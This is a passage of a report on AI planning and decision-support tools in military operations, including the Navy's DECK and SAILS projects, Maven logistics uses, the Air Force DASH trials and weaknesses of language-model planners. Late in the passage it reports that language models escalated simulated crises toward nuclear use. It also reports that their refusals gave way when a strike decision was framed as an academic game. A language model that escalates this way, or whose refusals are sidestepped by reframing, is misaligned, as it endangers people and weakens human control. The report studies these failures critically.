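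The Navy is introducing the Data Edge Collection Kit, or DECK. FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) reports that Navy Secretary John Phelan described it as a way to collect operational data aboard ships at sea and use it to retrain AI models. In principle, this could supply the wartime records that maintenance programs lack, provided the kits monitor pumps and engines as well as radars. Retraining also creates a testing problem. If two escorts retrain the same program on different data, they may get different forecasts for identical pumps, and a test of the original program no longer covers either version. FedTech reports no results to support Phelan's claims for DECK.

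### Maven's logistics uses

Maven is best known for targeting, but its use in logistics began before the 2026 war with Iran. Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) reported that the command, which moves troops, cargo and patients for the whole US military, had recently started using it.

When the war began in February 2026, the command moved data scientists and engineers into its operations center to work alongside the staff. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that they built about 33 applications in two weeks, with a target of 24 hours for a first working version. One searched diplomatic cables for news that could affect the command, such as restrictions on bases or overflights. Another took about 15 seconds to summarize the past day's movements for the commander, including how many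 were late, which used to take four or five people hours.

Those figures come from Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer. They measure speed and output, but a fast summary can still omit an important late aircraft. Neither application recommends what to do. They summarize what has happened for the commander, and the staff works out what to move next. The summaries are easier to check than a forecast because someone can compare them with the flight records.

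General Randall Reed, who leads the command, said in DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) that information technology and "smart" systems had helped the command develop options and make decisions faster. During the war, it sent aircraft and other assets through alternative ports and airfields and spread fuel across more storage sites. Reed did not separate the software's contribution from that of experienced planners, who would have looked for other airfields anyway.

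Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that Indo-Pacific Command was also developing a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool for "sustainment and risk", but gave no results for it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September Maven's uses extended to readiness and supply chains, and that officials had concluded from the war that they needed to plan against a 90-day picture of munitions.

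The assumption about heavy days matters far more over 90 days. At an average of six interceptors a day, the escorts and their replacements would use 540. A 95% chance of meeting demand would require about 587 if the days were independent and about 984 if they were fully correlated. Full correlation over three months is implausible, but even modest correlation would raise the requirement well above the independent forecast.

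In September 2026 the Army also gave a Palantir subsidiary a $48.1 million contract for software to replace nine older systems for ammunition records (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*). The software will track munitions from planning and production to use or disposal. Palantir has 12 months to develop it, so it is too early to know whether it will improve forecasts.

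### Why peacetime records mislead

Ammunition forecasts can be poor even in peacetime. Terrill cites an Army journal article that found that lower-level forecasts often rely on assumptions and past trends instead of the training that units plan to do. When a training schedule changes, the ammunition systems may not reflect the change in time.

Forces use supplies at different rates in war, so peacetime records can mislead a program that forecasts demand. Suppose each escort fires four interceptors a year in exercises. A program trained on those records would predict that the pair will use less than a tenth of an interceptor in four days, while the wartime average in the example is 24. Peacetime maintenance records have the same weakness, because ships in combat may run their engines harder and postpone repairs.

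Delivery times change as well. The US Navy lost access to fuel facilities in the Middle East because of Iranian attacks on bases and infrastructure. A Military Sealift Command official said this forced the Navy to rethink how it supplies ships at sea (Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran forced U.S. Navy to reinvent at-sea logistics*). If the replacement escort took six days instead of four, the group would need about 48 interceptors, even if the days were independent. A program that forecast consumption perfectly could still order too late if it used the peacetime sailing time.

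Shortages can also distort the records a program learns from. If an attack calls for nine interceptors and the escorts have four left, the log shows four used. A program that treats that figure as demand will underestimate the need and recommend too few next time. The records need to include how many the crews would have fired, or at least mark the days they ran out.

### Why mistakes surface late

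A bad supply forecast may look fine for days, whereas a crew learns within seconds whether an interceptor has missed. Suppose the escorts start with 40 interceptors, use nine a day, and must wait four days for new ones to arrive. If the commander orders today, the delivery comes when four interceptors remain. If the commander follows the advice to wait a day, the escorts have only those four for the fifth day, when they need nine. The mistake becomes obvious four days after the commander made it, too late for a new order to help.

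Luck can hide the same mistake altogether. With full correlation, the escorts have about a 91% chance of getting through the four days even though the order was late by the commander's own standard. If they do, the staff may conclude that the forecast was good. Similarly, once engineers have replaced a pump on the software's advice, nobody knows whether the old one would have failed. Testing some of the removed pumps ashore would help show whether they would have.

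At national level, replacing the most depleted US munitions may take up to 64 months, according to the Hoover Institution, so a shortage caused by a wrong forecast of wartime use can last longer than the war itself. The staff can catch smaller errors sooner by saving each forecast and comparing it with actual use every day. If the escorts fired nine interceptors a day, they would have used 18 after two days instead of the expected 12, which would give the staff good reason to question the forecast before the launchers are empty.

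## How does software generate whole courses of action, and how good are they?

The programs that assign interceptors, order fuel and predict repairs each handle one part of the frigate's problem. Course-of-action software drafts plans that cover all the parts and ranks them for the staff and the commander.

### From the commander's intent to a ranked list

The work has six steps:

1. Encode: the program turns the facts and the commander's intent into data. "Save the frigate without losing an escort" becomes a goal and a limit, and each ship becomes an entry with a position, speed, fuel and missiles.
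2. Generate: it combines ships, tasks and times into candidate plans.
3. Check feasibility: it removes plans that break a physical limit or an order.
4. Simulate: it plays the remaining plans against one or more enemy plans.
5. Score: it rates the results on criteria such as protection and speed.
6. Present: it gives the staff a short list, ideally with the reasons and assumptions behind each plan.

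Listing plans is much faster than testing them. Suppose each escort can tow the frigate, guard it, search for the submarine or leave for the convoy, and can start at any hour in the next two days. Each escort then has 192 options, and two escorts have 36,864 combinations. A computer can list these almost instantly, but simulating them at ten seconds each would take a little over four days, and the repair should be complete by then.

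The feasibility check reduces the number of plans to consider. The frigate will drift into missile range in 40 hours, so if a crew needs four hours to rig the tow, the program can reject every plan that starts the rigging after hour 36. But the check enforces only the limits that somebody has entered. If nobody entered the rigging time, the program would accept a plan that starts at hour 39, and the frigate would be six nautical miles inside the missiles' range before it began to move away.

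### A South Korean design for each planning stage

Few developers publish how their planning software works. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes one design in detail. Park is an officer at South Korea's defence ministry, and Kim works for the country's defence research agency. Their design follows the stages of army staff planning in order and uses a different technique for each.

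The first stage is mission analysis. A language model reads the order from higher headquarters, which has five standard parts: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. It extracts the stated tasks and infers others. In one example, the stated task is to secure an objective area, and the program infers that the unit must first secure the route there. It also records a river across the area as a constraint. Park and colleagues want more precision here than at any other stage, because a mistake carries over into every plan that follows. Even a good simulation can't correct the mistake, because it would test plans for the wrong mission.

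Other programs map the enemy's positions. They start with a template from the enemy's doctrine, which might put command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery behind hills. The software adjusts the template to the real terrain and adds the units that sensors have found. A generative model, which produces new data resembling its training examples, then estimates where the remaining units are. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines, which is useful provided the simulation also distinguishes between them. The estimates will be wrong if the enemy departs from doctrine, and an enemy who knows about the template could put decoys where the software expects real units.

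Park and colleagues use AI for only part of the work. They consider simple rules enough for a first description of the battlefield, and note that ordinary digital maps already combine layers such as roads, rivers and high ground.

Park and colleagues give an example of plan generation in which a battalion must secure a hill and a road against two enemy companies and a platoon, with another company behind them. Ridges across the battalion's path help the defenders, while the road runs in the direction of the attack and helps the battalion move. They write that, given the right data, current AI can generate every possible course of action. This claim is too optimistic to be of much use. If the battalion has five units, each with six possible tasks and four possible start times, there are nearly eight million combinations. The program will have to discard most of them before simulating any,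 and a poor rule for discarding them could remove the best plan.

The simulation needs less detail at higher levels of command. For a large headquarters, Park and colleagues represent each unit by a symbol and a single number for its combat power. For a company, the simulation can show individual weapons. It must also keep units inside their assigned areas and move soldiers in their platoons. Otherwise, the winning plan might depend on a mixture of troops that no commander could assemble.

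Current simulations use fixed rules. Park and colleagues want to replace the rules with a model that learns from military doctrine, historical battles and plans that experts have judged best. Such a model could capture more of a modern battle than a few rules can, but it could also learn to give high scores to plans that resemble the experts' favourites, whether or not those plans would work.

In the last stage, the software compares the plans by their chance of success, expected damage and reliability, and shows in which phase each gains or loses an advantage. The commander makes the decision. The design has no test results yet, and Park and colleagues leave simulation experiments to future work.

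### Rules, search, simulated practice and language models

Developers have four main ways to generate and test plans, and a single product can combine them.

| Method | How it produces a plan | Main strength | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner | Applies if-then rules that experts wrote from doctrine | The staff can trace each step | No suitable rule for an unexpected situation |
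| Optimisation and search | Compares combinations against a stated goal and limits | Keeps to the limits, even with many ships and tasks | Ignores anything missing from the goal and limits |
| Reinforcement learning | Plays a simulated battle many times and adjusts towards higher rewards | Can find tactics that planners have not considered | Learns to exploit mistakes in the simulator |
| Language-model agents | Read orders and write plans in words, often with other programs as tools | Can use written orders and explain a plan in ordinary language | Invented facts, impossible movements, different answers to the same question |

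The rule "tow any disabled ship away from a hostile coast" works for the frigate until the patrol aircraft reports a possible submarine. A search algorithm can compare towing with guarding, but only if someone has included the submarine in the problem. A reinforcement-learning program might find a useful combination of towing and guarding after thousands of simulated attempts. But it may also learn to tow at full speed in a storm if its simulator never lets a tow line break.

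Park and colleagues see a similar trade-off. They value rule-based systems because officers can follow the reasoning, and criticise programs that go straight from raw data to an answer because officers often can't. Their design keeps the stages separate so staff can inspect the mission analysis before looking at the plans.

Language models have made it much quicker to write a first draft of a course of action. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, an experimental system by Goecks and colleagues that receives military doctrine along with its instructions. A commander enters the mission as text or an image, and the system produces courses of action within seconds.

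A language model's draft plan improves when other software tests it. In *IFPV* (2026), several language-model agents plan at different levels, and a simulated enemy then attacks the plan. This raised mission success by 19.4% and cut the average cost of an operation by 41.7%, compared with a language model that wrote the plan in one step. Both figures come from simulation, and a one-step language model is a fairly weak baseline. The results support adding a simulated enemy, but they can't show whether the agents plan better than a trained staff.

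### Two plans for the frigate

Suppose two plans for the frigate have passed the feasibility check. In the first, one escort starts towing the frigate at once. In the second, both escorts stay free to defend the drifting frigate until one of them starts the tow, by hour 36 at the latest.

The staff estimates a 60% chance of a missile attack and a 40% chance of a submarine attack. In the simulation, towing at once saves the frigate in 90% of missile attacks but only 15% of submarine attacks, because the towing escort can't manoeuvre freely. Defending first saves it in 80% of attacks of either kind. Overall, towing at once saves the frigate in 60% of cases and defending first in 80%, so their protection scores are 0.6 and 0.8.

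The program also scores speed (how soon the frigate gets away from the coast) and sustainment (the fuel and missiles the escorts will have left). It multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The last two columns show the totals for two sets of weights, each listed in the order protection, speed, sustainment.

| Plan | Protection | Speed | Sustainment | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
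|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow at once | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | **0.68** |
| Defend in place first | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | **0.66** | 0.62 |

The software recommends defending with the first set of weights and towing with the second, although the situation at sea is the same. If the weight for sustainment stays at 0.2, the recommendation switches when the weight for speed rises above about 0.31.

The simulation is too imprecise to establish a lead of 0.01. If the protection score of 0.8 came from 100 simulated attacks, chance would typically move it by about 0.04 and the plan's total by 0.02. The plans are therefore effectively tied under the first set of weights, and the staff should discuss how they differ.

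Leaving out an enemy plan would do more damage. Park and colleagues propose to simulate each friendly plan against the enemy's most likely one. In the frigate example, the program would test plans only against missiles. Towing would score 0.9 for protection and win by 0.80 to 0.66 with the first set of weights. The recommendation would look much more convincing because the simulation left out the submarine.

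Adding up weighted scores can also hide a good compromise. Suppose a third plan, to tow the frigate for 12 hours and then stop to defend it, scores 0.69 for protection, 0.64 for speed and 0.54 for sustainment. No set of weights would put this plan first, because each of its scores is slightly below the average of the other two plans' scores. Yet it is the only plan that scores at least 0.5 on everything. A commander who wants a plan with no serious weakness would probably prefer it, and the software could find it by setting a minimum for each score before ranking the totals.

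Comparing plans without numbers, as the US Naval War College advises, avoids this false precision, though the staff must still decide how much protection to give up for a faster escape. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, examines COA-GPT and warns more broadly against relying too heavily on measurable quantities. He cites Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who used counts of enemy dead to measure progress in Vietnam. Similarly, none of the frigate's three scores measures whether the convoy gets its escort on time.

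### The Air Force's DASH trials

The best-known public trials of this kind of software are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week trial in Las Vegas, software teams build tools alongside the battle managers who will use them. Battle managers direct aircraft and match them to tasks during an operation. The Air Force has divided command and control, including battle managers' work, into 52 decisions, and each of the 2025 trials concentrated on one function.

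| Trial | Task for the software | Software teams | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Recommend what actions to take against an object | 5 | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 7 | Over 6,000 solutions from each of two vendors for about 20 problems |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | 7 | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of people's |
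| MASH, May 2026 | Do all three tasks in sequence | 7 | Faster decisions, no error rates |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and generate courses of action | Several | No performance figures |

These courses of action are smaller than a fleet commander's. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a task that starts with a weapon the software has already matched to a target. The software then adds the support the attack needs over time, such as refuelling or jamming. This is a real planning problem, but the software doesn't have to decide what the whole campaign should achieve.

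#### DASH-1 and DASH-2

In DASH-1, the software had to work out which actions toward an object, such as an enemy to attack, a crew to rescue or a unit to resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software.

Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the average decision took one-seventh as long with the software as without it. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone, with a similar error rate. Henley, who writes for the Air Force's public affairs staff, gives neither the error rate nor the number of decisions. Practice may explain part of the gain, since the battle managers always used the software in their second scenario. Having half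 the crews start with the software would have separated its effect from that of practice.

DASH-2 was closer to the weapon-assignment problem than to planning a whole operation. In 45-minute simulations, the software gave battle managers a ranked list of weapon systems for each target, often with reasons. One target might need two weapons on different aircraft, an intelligence aircraft and a data link. An airman quoted in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) said the matching took about ten minutes without the tools. The lists included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers and satellites, which some of the battle managers had never learned to use. One battle manager, who usually thought of reconnaissance aircraft when he needed a sensor, saw that a satellite could do the job without putting a crew in danger.

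In one hour, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem, according to the US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours to review those for a single problem, so in practice the officer would see only the top-ranked ones.

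The department also reported that the software was about as accurate as people. A single correction to one vendor's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to over 90%. Out of 6,000 solutions, 1,800 would be invalid at 70% and 600 at 90%, so the tool's value depends on keeping invalid solutions out of the top ranks.

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the project, gave a less favourable account. He said people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that in one case the software proposed infrared-guided weapons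 in cloudy weather. A busy officer could easily miss that mistake, because the plan would name a real weapon, a real aircraft and a target within range.

The official claim of equal accuracy may still be true, since people also propose bad plans, but none of these accounts includes the human error rate. Claude expected developers to reduce the software's errors if they had more than two weeks. The claims about speed vary too. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said recommendations came sixteen times faster, while Breaking Defense used the number of plans per minute to calculate a 400-fold difference.

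#### DASH-3

DASH-3 produced the most impressive result. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve problems that involved several services. They planned airstrikes, found new bases for aircraft and investigated an unusual radio signal. They also had to protect a disabled, drifting Navy vessel, a problem that resembled the frigate's.

People took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and the Air Force judged 48% of them viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% of those from the best software tool. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software could produce plans in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, timing and routes. The organisers saw no hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact).

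Ohlund explained several limits of the comparison to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*:

- The problems were deliberately unfamiliar to the people. Most had trained for air operations, and one junior participant with two years of training had no experience with electronic warfare.
- The experiment used unclassified approximations of real networks and weapons data, so the battle managers could not rely on figures they knew from work.
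- Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. Under time pressure, people forgot or misremembered details that the software could look up.
- The company behind the best tool had put all the data into a common form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its program.
- Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

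The data preparation weakens this result more than the unfamiliar problems do. Unfamiliar problems do occur in war, and a tool that helps an inexperienced officer with them would be very useful. But in combat a company won't have time to clean the spreadsheets first, and the battle managers might also have done better with clean data. A fairer trial would give the software and the battle managers the same prepared data and include a third group of people who use the software.

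The 97% figure is also the best score among several tools. If six tools each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 80% chance of being viable, the best of the six scores would average about 89% through luck alone. Luck of that size can't explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but a buyer needs to know how the other tools scored and whether the same tool would score highest again.

"Viable" is also a modest standard. A viable plan could work, but it may not be the best one or survive the enemy's response. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that military planning rarely has a single correct answer, so ordinary AI tests are a poor fit. One DASH-3 participant described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. She liked the tools, but her description is more cautious than the headline figure.

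Weather had only a small part in the trial. Organisers announced events such as an airfield closure manually, because their simulation could not fully include weather data. DASH-3 therefore did not properly test for the kind of error the software had made with clouds two months earlier. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

#### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in a trial called MASH, for Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint. One program recommended actions, a second matched weapons to them, and a third built the courses of action. Different companies could supply the three programs, and an orchestrator from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Space Force members worked alongside the Air Force crews and tested the software's reasoning, with developers sitting behind them.

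Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but could finish five or six in that time with the software. This is encouraging, though it is one team's experience and the team had gained a week of practice. The organisers also noticed more and better courses of action in the second week, after the developers responded to criticism.

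In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. He gave no error rates. Error rates matter more when programs run in sequence, because the third can build a detailed plan around a bad choice by the first.

The Air Force held another trial later in July, which Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes as a test of action recommendations and rapid courses of action. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement while the crews were working. Henley's article of the same title reports that software measured each run as it happened and showed the results to vendors and operators, but it doesn't include the measurements. Ohlund said the experiments would keep focusing on game theory, the mathematics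 of choices that depend on what an opponent does. This is sensible because an enemy can learn to expect a plan that the software always ranks first.

### Why an Army brigade left this work to its staff

Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade in the 101st Airborne Division reached a less favourable conclusion about language models in spring 2026. The brigade had spent a year adapting the models to military doctrine, and each staff section had its own chatbot. In April it took them to a training center in Louisiana for a realistic exercise against a live opposing force.

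Bell did not use the AI models to develop courses of action and left that work to his staff. He told Breaking Defense that the models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" (*Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026). A program that has learned mainly from text can write a fluent order to move behind a ridge without working out whether the ridge hides the soldiers from the enemy.

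The brigade found the models useful before and after that step. They helped with mission analysis and let the brigade send its subordinate units a warning order, an early notice of a coming task, in under half an hour. Bell said the battalions had their defensive orders done 72 hours ahead of time, which let them rehearse and build more obstacles. The staff also used AI to process more than 25,000 short intelligence reports in ten days. The time saved on these jobs gave the brigade more time for wargaming, and Bell thought AI could help test courses of action that people had written.

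This was one commander's judgement, and the brigade did not directly compare plans made by people and software. It is also consistent with DASH-3, because the Air Force's tools received tables of weapons, ranges and probabilities for a narrow task, while Bell had to fit infantry, obstacles and drones to a piece of ground. Both cases suggest that software plans better when developers give it a well-defined problem and specialised data. For the frigate, distances, speeds and fuel are much easier to put in a table than the intentions of the possible submarine's captain.

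### Errors of language models as planners

According to *IFPV*, language models doing this work may invent facts and have substantial difficulty predicting what an action will change. A model might assign a third escort to the frigate when only two exist, or plan a tow at 12 knots when the escorts can manage five. Ordinary software can catch both mistakes by comparing the plan with the data layer. An unsupported judgement, such as a statement that the submarine has probably left, is harder to catch because no record contradicts it.

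The second weakness is that the steps of a plan may conflict with each other. A language model may assign an escort to tow the frigate in the morning and search for the submarine at noon. Each order is reasonable by itself, but the search leaves no ship to tow the frigate. A simulator or scheduling program that tracks every ship from hour to hour will find the conflict, which is a strong reason to have the language model draft the plan and another program check it.

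Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, because they usually choose each word partly at random. Suppose a staff enters the frigate's situation 20 times and gets 12 recommendations to tow and eight to defend. An officer who runs the program once sees only a confident case for one plan. Running it many times would reveal the disagreement, but towing doesn't have a 60% chance of success just because the program recommends it in 60% of runs.

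Small changes in the question can also affect the answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) draws on earlier research into models' inconsistency in military crisis simulations and their sensitivity to the format of a prompt. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language of the prompt changes the choices of nine models. In its scenario, two invented countries compete for a resource, and only one of them has nuclear weapons. In each round, the model picks a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch). Every model gets the same history before the tenth round, so a different choice in that round must come from the language. An allied headquarters could test its own software the same way, by entering one situation in English, French and Japanese.

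Some models in that experiment refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Developers therefore can't rely on such refusals to keep a dangerous option out of a plan, because the staff's planning software may present every decision as a game or simulation.

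Language models have repeatedly escalated simulated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which five models played countries during a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. In another experiment, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old by 2026, so the results are better evidence that models differ than of how a current model will behave.

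Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models as the leaders of nuclear powers and again found large differences. The models readily threatened to use nuclear weapons, used tactical ones less often, and rarely reached full nuclear war. Accidents in the simulation could raise a move above the level a model had chosen. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war in two games, both times only because of such accidents, although it had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

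Park and colleagues cite Payne's experiment as evidence that language models can reason strategically against an opponent. The experiment supports that claim, but it also showed a serious gap in the models' choices. When losing, they sometimes became less aggressive but never made even a symbolic concession. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder for the models to learn than escalation, or that they treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation.

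A fleet staff plans at a much lower level than a national leader, so the models may behave differently at that level. The staff can check this by looking for plans that the software leaves out. For the frigate, one such plan is to evacuate the crew, sink the ship and send both escorts to the convoy. A commander may reject this plan immediately, but if the program never generates it, later scoring or simulation won't bring it to the commander's attention.

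## What does a commander see, and what can he or she do with a recommendation?

Watch officers and planners usually work at the screen where a recommended plan appears, and the commander may see only a briefing they have prepared from it. The design of the screen still affects the commander, because a staff that sees one plan with no runner-up can't easily brief the alternatives. For the frigate, the display could hold six kinds of information:

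| Element | What the staff might see | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | The ships, the coast, the believed range of its missiles and the area where the submarine could be | How old is each position? |
| Alert | Frigate reaches missile range in 12 hours, no tow ordered | What triggered it, and who else received it? |
| Confidence score | Submarine, 40% | A 40% chance of what? |
| Ranked options | Defend first, 0.66; tow at once, 0.65 | How close are they, and which plans did the software discard? |
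| Reasons | An escort can't manoeuvre freely while towing | What would change the recommendation? |
| Sources | The patrol aircraft's report, with its time and author | Do several entries repeat one report? |

The commander can respond in six ways:

1. Accept: the staff turns the plan into an order.
2. Amend: the commander keeps the plan but changes a detail, such as starting the tow at hour 30 instead of hour 36. The software should then repeat its feasibility check.
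3. Ask why: the staff looks at the evidence, the assumptions and the plans that came close.
4. Change the criteria: the commander gives speed more weight, for example, and the software ranks the plans again.
5. Reject: the planners start again, with or without the software.
6. Delegate: the commander lets the senior escort captain choose when to start the tow, within stated limits.

With the weights used for the scores in the table, the software recommends defending first because the staff put the chance of a submarine attack, rather than a missile attack, at 40%. If that chance were below about 37%, the software would recommend towing at once. A commander who asks why and learns this may decide to send the patrol aircraft back to search again before choosing either plan.

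Changing the criteria is more dangerous than amending one plan, because commanders can adjust the weights until their preferred plan ranks first. The record should therefore keep the original weights and ranking next to the new ones. The software also needs a rule for when nobody responds, and the staff should know that rule in advance.

### SAILS as a specification

The Navy's SAILS project, short for Situational Awareness by Intelligent Learning Systems, offers an unusually detailed public list of what such a screen should provide. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, published the request to companies in May 2025. According to DefenseScoop, it asked for:

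- **Track confidence scores:** models that estimate how far the watch officers can rely on each track.
- **Threshold alerts:** warnings when a value crosses a set limit.
- **Resource recommendations:** advice on where to send sensors, ships and aircraft, taking account of bandwidth, geography, the reliability of each sensor, the model's past performance and the availability of watch officers.
- **Adjustment in ordinary language:** a way for users to change the model's goals, factors and limits.
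- **Explanation:** a decision process that is "maximally interpretable and/or explainable".
- **Access by role:** different permissions for different users.

*Navy wants AI tools to boost data processing, resource distribution* (Albon, 2025) also describes tools to process approvals and standardise data entry. It is sensible to consider watch officers' time, because a recommendation to launch another drone is useless if nobody is free to watch its video.

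The most ambitious feature is letting officers adjust the software's goals in ordinary language. An officer who types "give submarines more weight" might want the software to search for them harder, to warn about them sooner or to avoid plans that expose a towing escort. The software should show how it has interpreted the instruction before applying it, including the old and new numbers and any change in the recommended plan. If every watch officer can change the goals, the recommendations may shift to somebody else's priorities while the commander is asleep.

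Another Navy request, Navy SBIR's *Enhanced Language-oriented Data for Track Management and Data Analytics*, asks small businesses for a "restricted natural language", which allows only certain words and sentence forms, to represent data about tracks. The data would feed decision aids and the common operational picture. A restricted language is less convenient than free typing, but the computer is less likely to misinterpret it.

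Companies had until 6 June 2025 to respond to the SAILS request. CDO Magazine's *US Navy Seeks Commercial AI Systems to Enhance Effectiveness of Op Centers* (2025) reports that they were to cite real uses of their products and follow the innovation unit's guidelines on responsible AI. According to MeriTalk, the winners would then adapt and test their tools with government engineers and intended users, including operators ashore. No contract award or test result appears to be public. ExecutiveBiz's *The Navy's AI Playbook* lists AI already in use in the operations centers in 2026, but does not connect any of it to SAILS. The project is therefore good evidence of what the Navy wanted on the screen, but not of how well such a screen works.

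### When a confidence score means something

A program's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the scored events happen. For example, about 80% of the contacts it scores at 80% for "submarine" should turn out to be submarines. If only 55% do, an officer who reads the score as a probability will be far too confident. Engineers can often correct the scale by comparing past scores with what the contacts turned out to be.

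A developer first has to define what the score measures. A track confidence of 80% could be the chance that the object exists, that it is within a certain distance of the plotted position, or that its label is correct. The frigate's staff might be almost sure that the aircraft heard something but very unsure whether it was a submarine.

Calibration can also fail when the software moves to a different sea. Suppose half of the contacts in the training data were submarines, and the program learned to score a certain kind of sound at 80%, or odds of four to one. In the waters around the frigate, only one contact in ten is a submarine. If the program is otherwise accurate, the same sound now implies odds of four to nine, or a chance of about 31%. The sonar and the program work as they did before, so the score is still 80%, which is far too high.

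That error is large enough to reverse the advice about the frigate. The software switches between defending and towing at a submarine-attack chance of 37%, so the staff's 40% needs to be right to within three percentage points, and few estimates of this kind will be that accurate. If a perfectly calibrated program scores 100 contacts at 40%, the observed share will typically differ from 40% by about five points through chance alone. Even 100 checked cases are hard to collect, because for many contacts the staff never find out what made the sound.

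A calibrated score can still be useless. If one contact in ten is a submarine, a program that gives every contact a score of 10% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose where to search. Buyers should therefore test both calibration and whether the program scores real submarines higher than whales and fishing boats.

Threshold alerts depend on both properties. If missing a submarine is 20 times as bad as investigating a false contact, an alert is worth sending whenever the chance of a submarine exceeds one in 21, or about 5%. With a calibrated score, the commander can set that threshold deliberately. But of 100 alerts close to the threshold, about 95 would be false, and each takes some of the watch officers' attention. The alert will also switch on and off if the score fluctuates around the threshold, so designers often use a lower threshold for clearing an alert than for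 raising it.

### What explanations add

In GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy's Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge*, Rear Admiral BryerJoyner says operational staff must understand how AI develops its recommendations so that they can compare those recommendations with the mission, the planning assumptions and ethical standards. The Navy is also preparing its officers through a master's programme in applied AI, which Taylor reports was to start at the Naval Postgraduate School in June 2026.

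A recommendation can be bad even when the explanation for it is true. "Tow at once, because the frigate will reach missile range in 40 hours" gives an accurate reason but leaves out the submarine. CSET warned that language models can also fabricate reasons. Staff can check a link to the patrol aircraft's report, or test a claim that the advice changes at 37%, much more easily than they can check a fluent paragraph.

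*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) notes that explanations in medical software have had different effects on performance in different studies. It suggests that one cause is the usual design, in which the software offers an answer and the user accepts or ignores it. The answer often comes after an expert has already formed a judgement, and the software may offer answers only in easy cases, where the expert needs little help.

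Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating difficult simulated cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The screens combined eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan. One version let the physician choose a treatment and see the predicted risk of needing a second drug. The items affected different parts of the physicians' reasoning, such as resolving a contradiction or considering an alternative. Physicians valued an item when it was relevant to their current question and gave them new information.

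Sepsis resembles the frigate's problem in some ways, since experts disagree about treatment and delay can kill. But the study examined how physicians reasoned, so it doesn't establish that the screens would save patients or that similar screens would save ships. It does support giving a fleet staff something more useful than a recommendation with a paragraph of reasons, such as a timeline on which a planner could move the start of the tow and see how the risks change.

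### The TADMUS display

The US Navy tested a display of this kind in the 1990s. Its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme followed the Vincennes disaster and studied decisions in a ship's combat information center. The researchers started from how experienced officers think. These officers often recognise a familiar pattern, and when the evidence is confusing, they try out a possible explanation.

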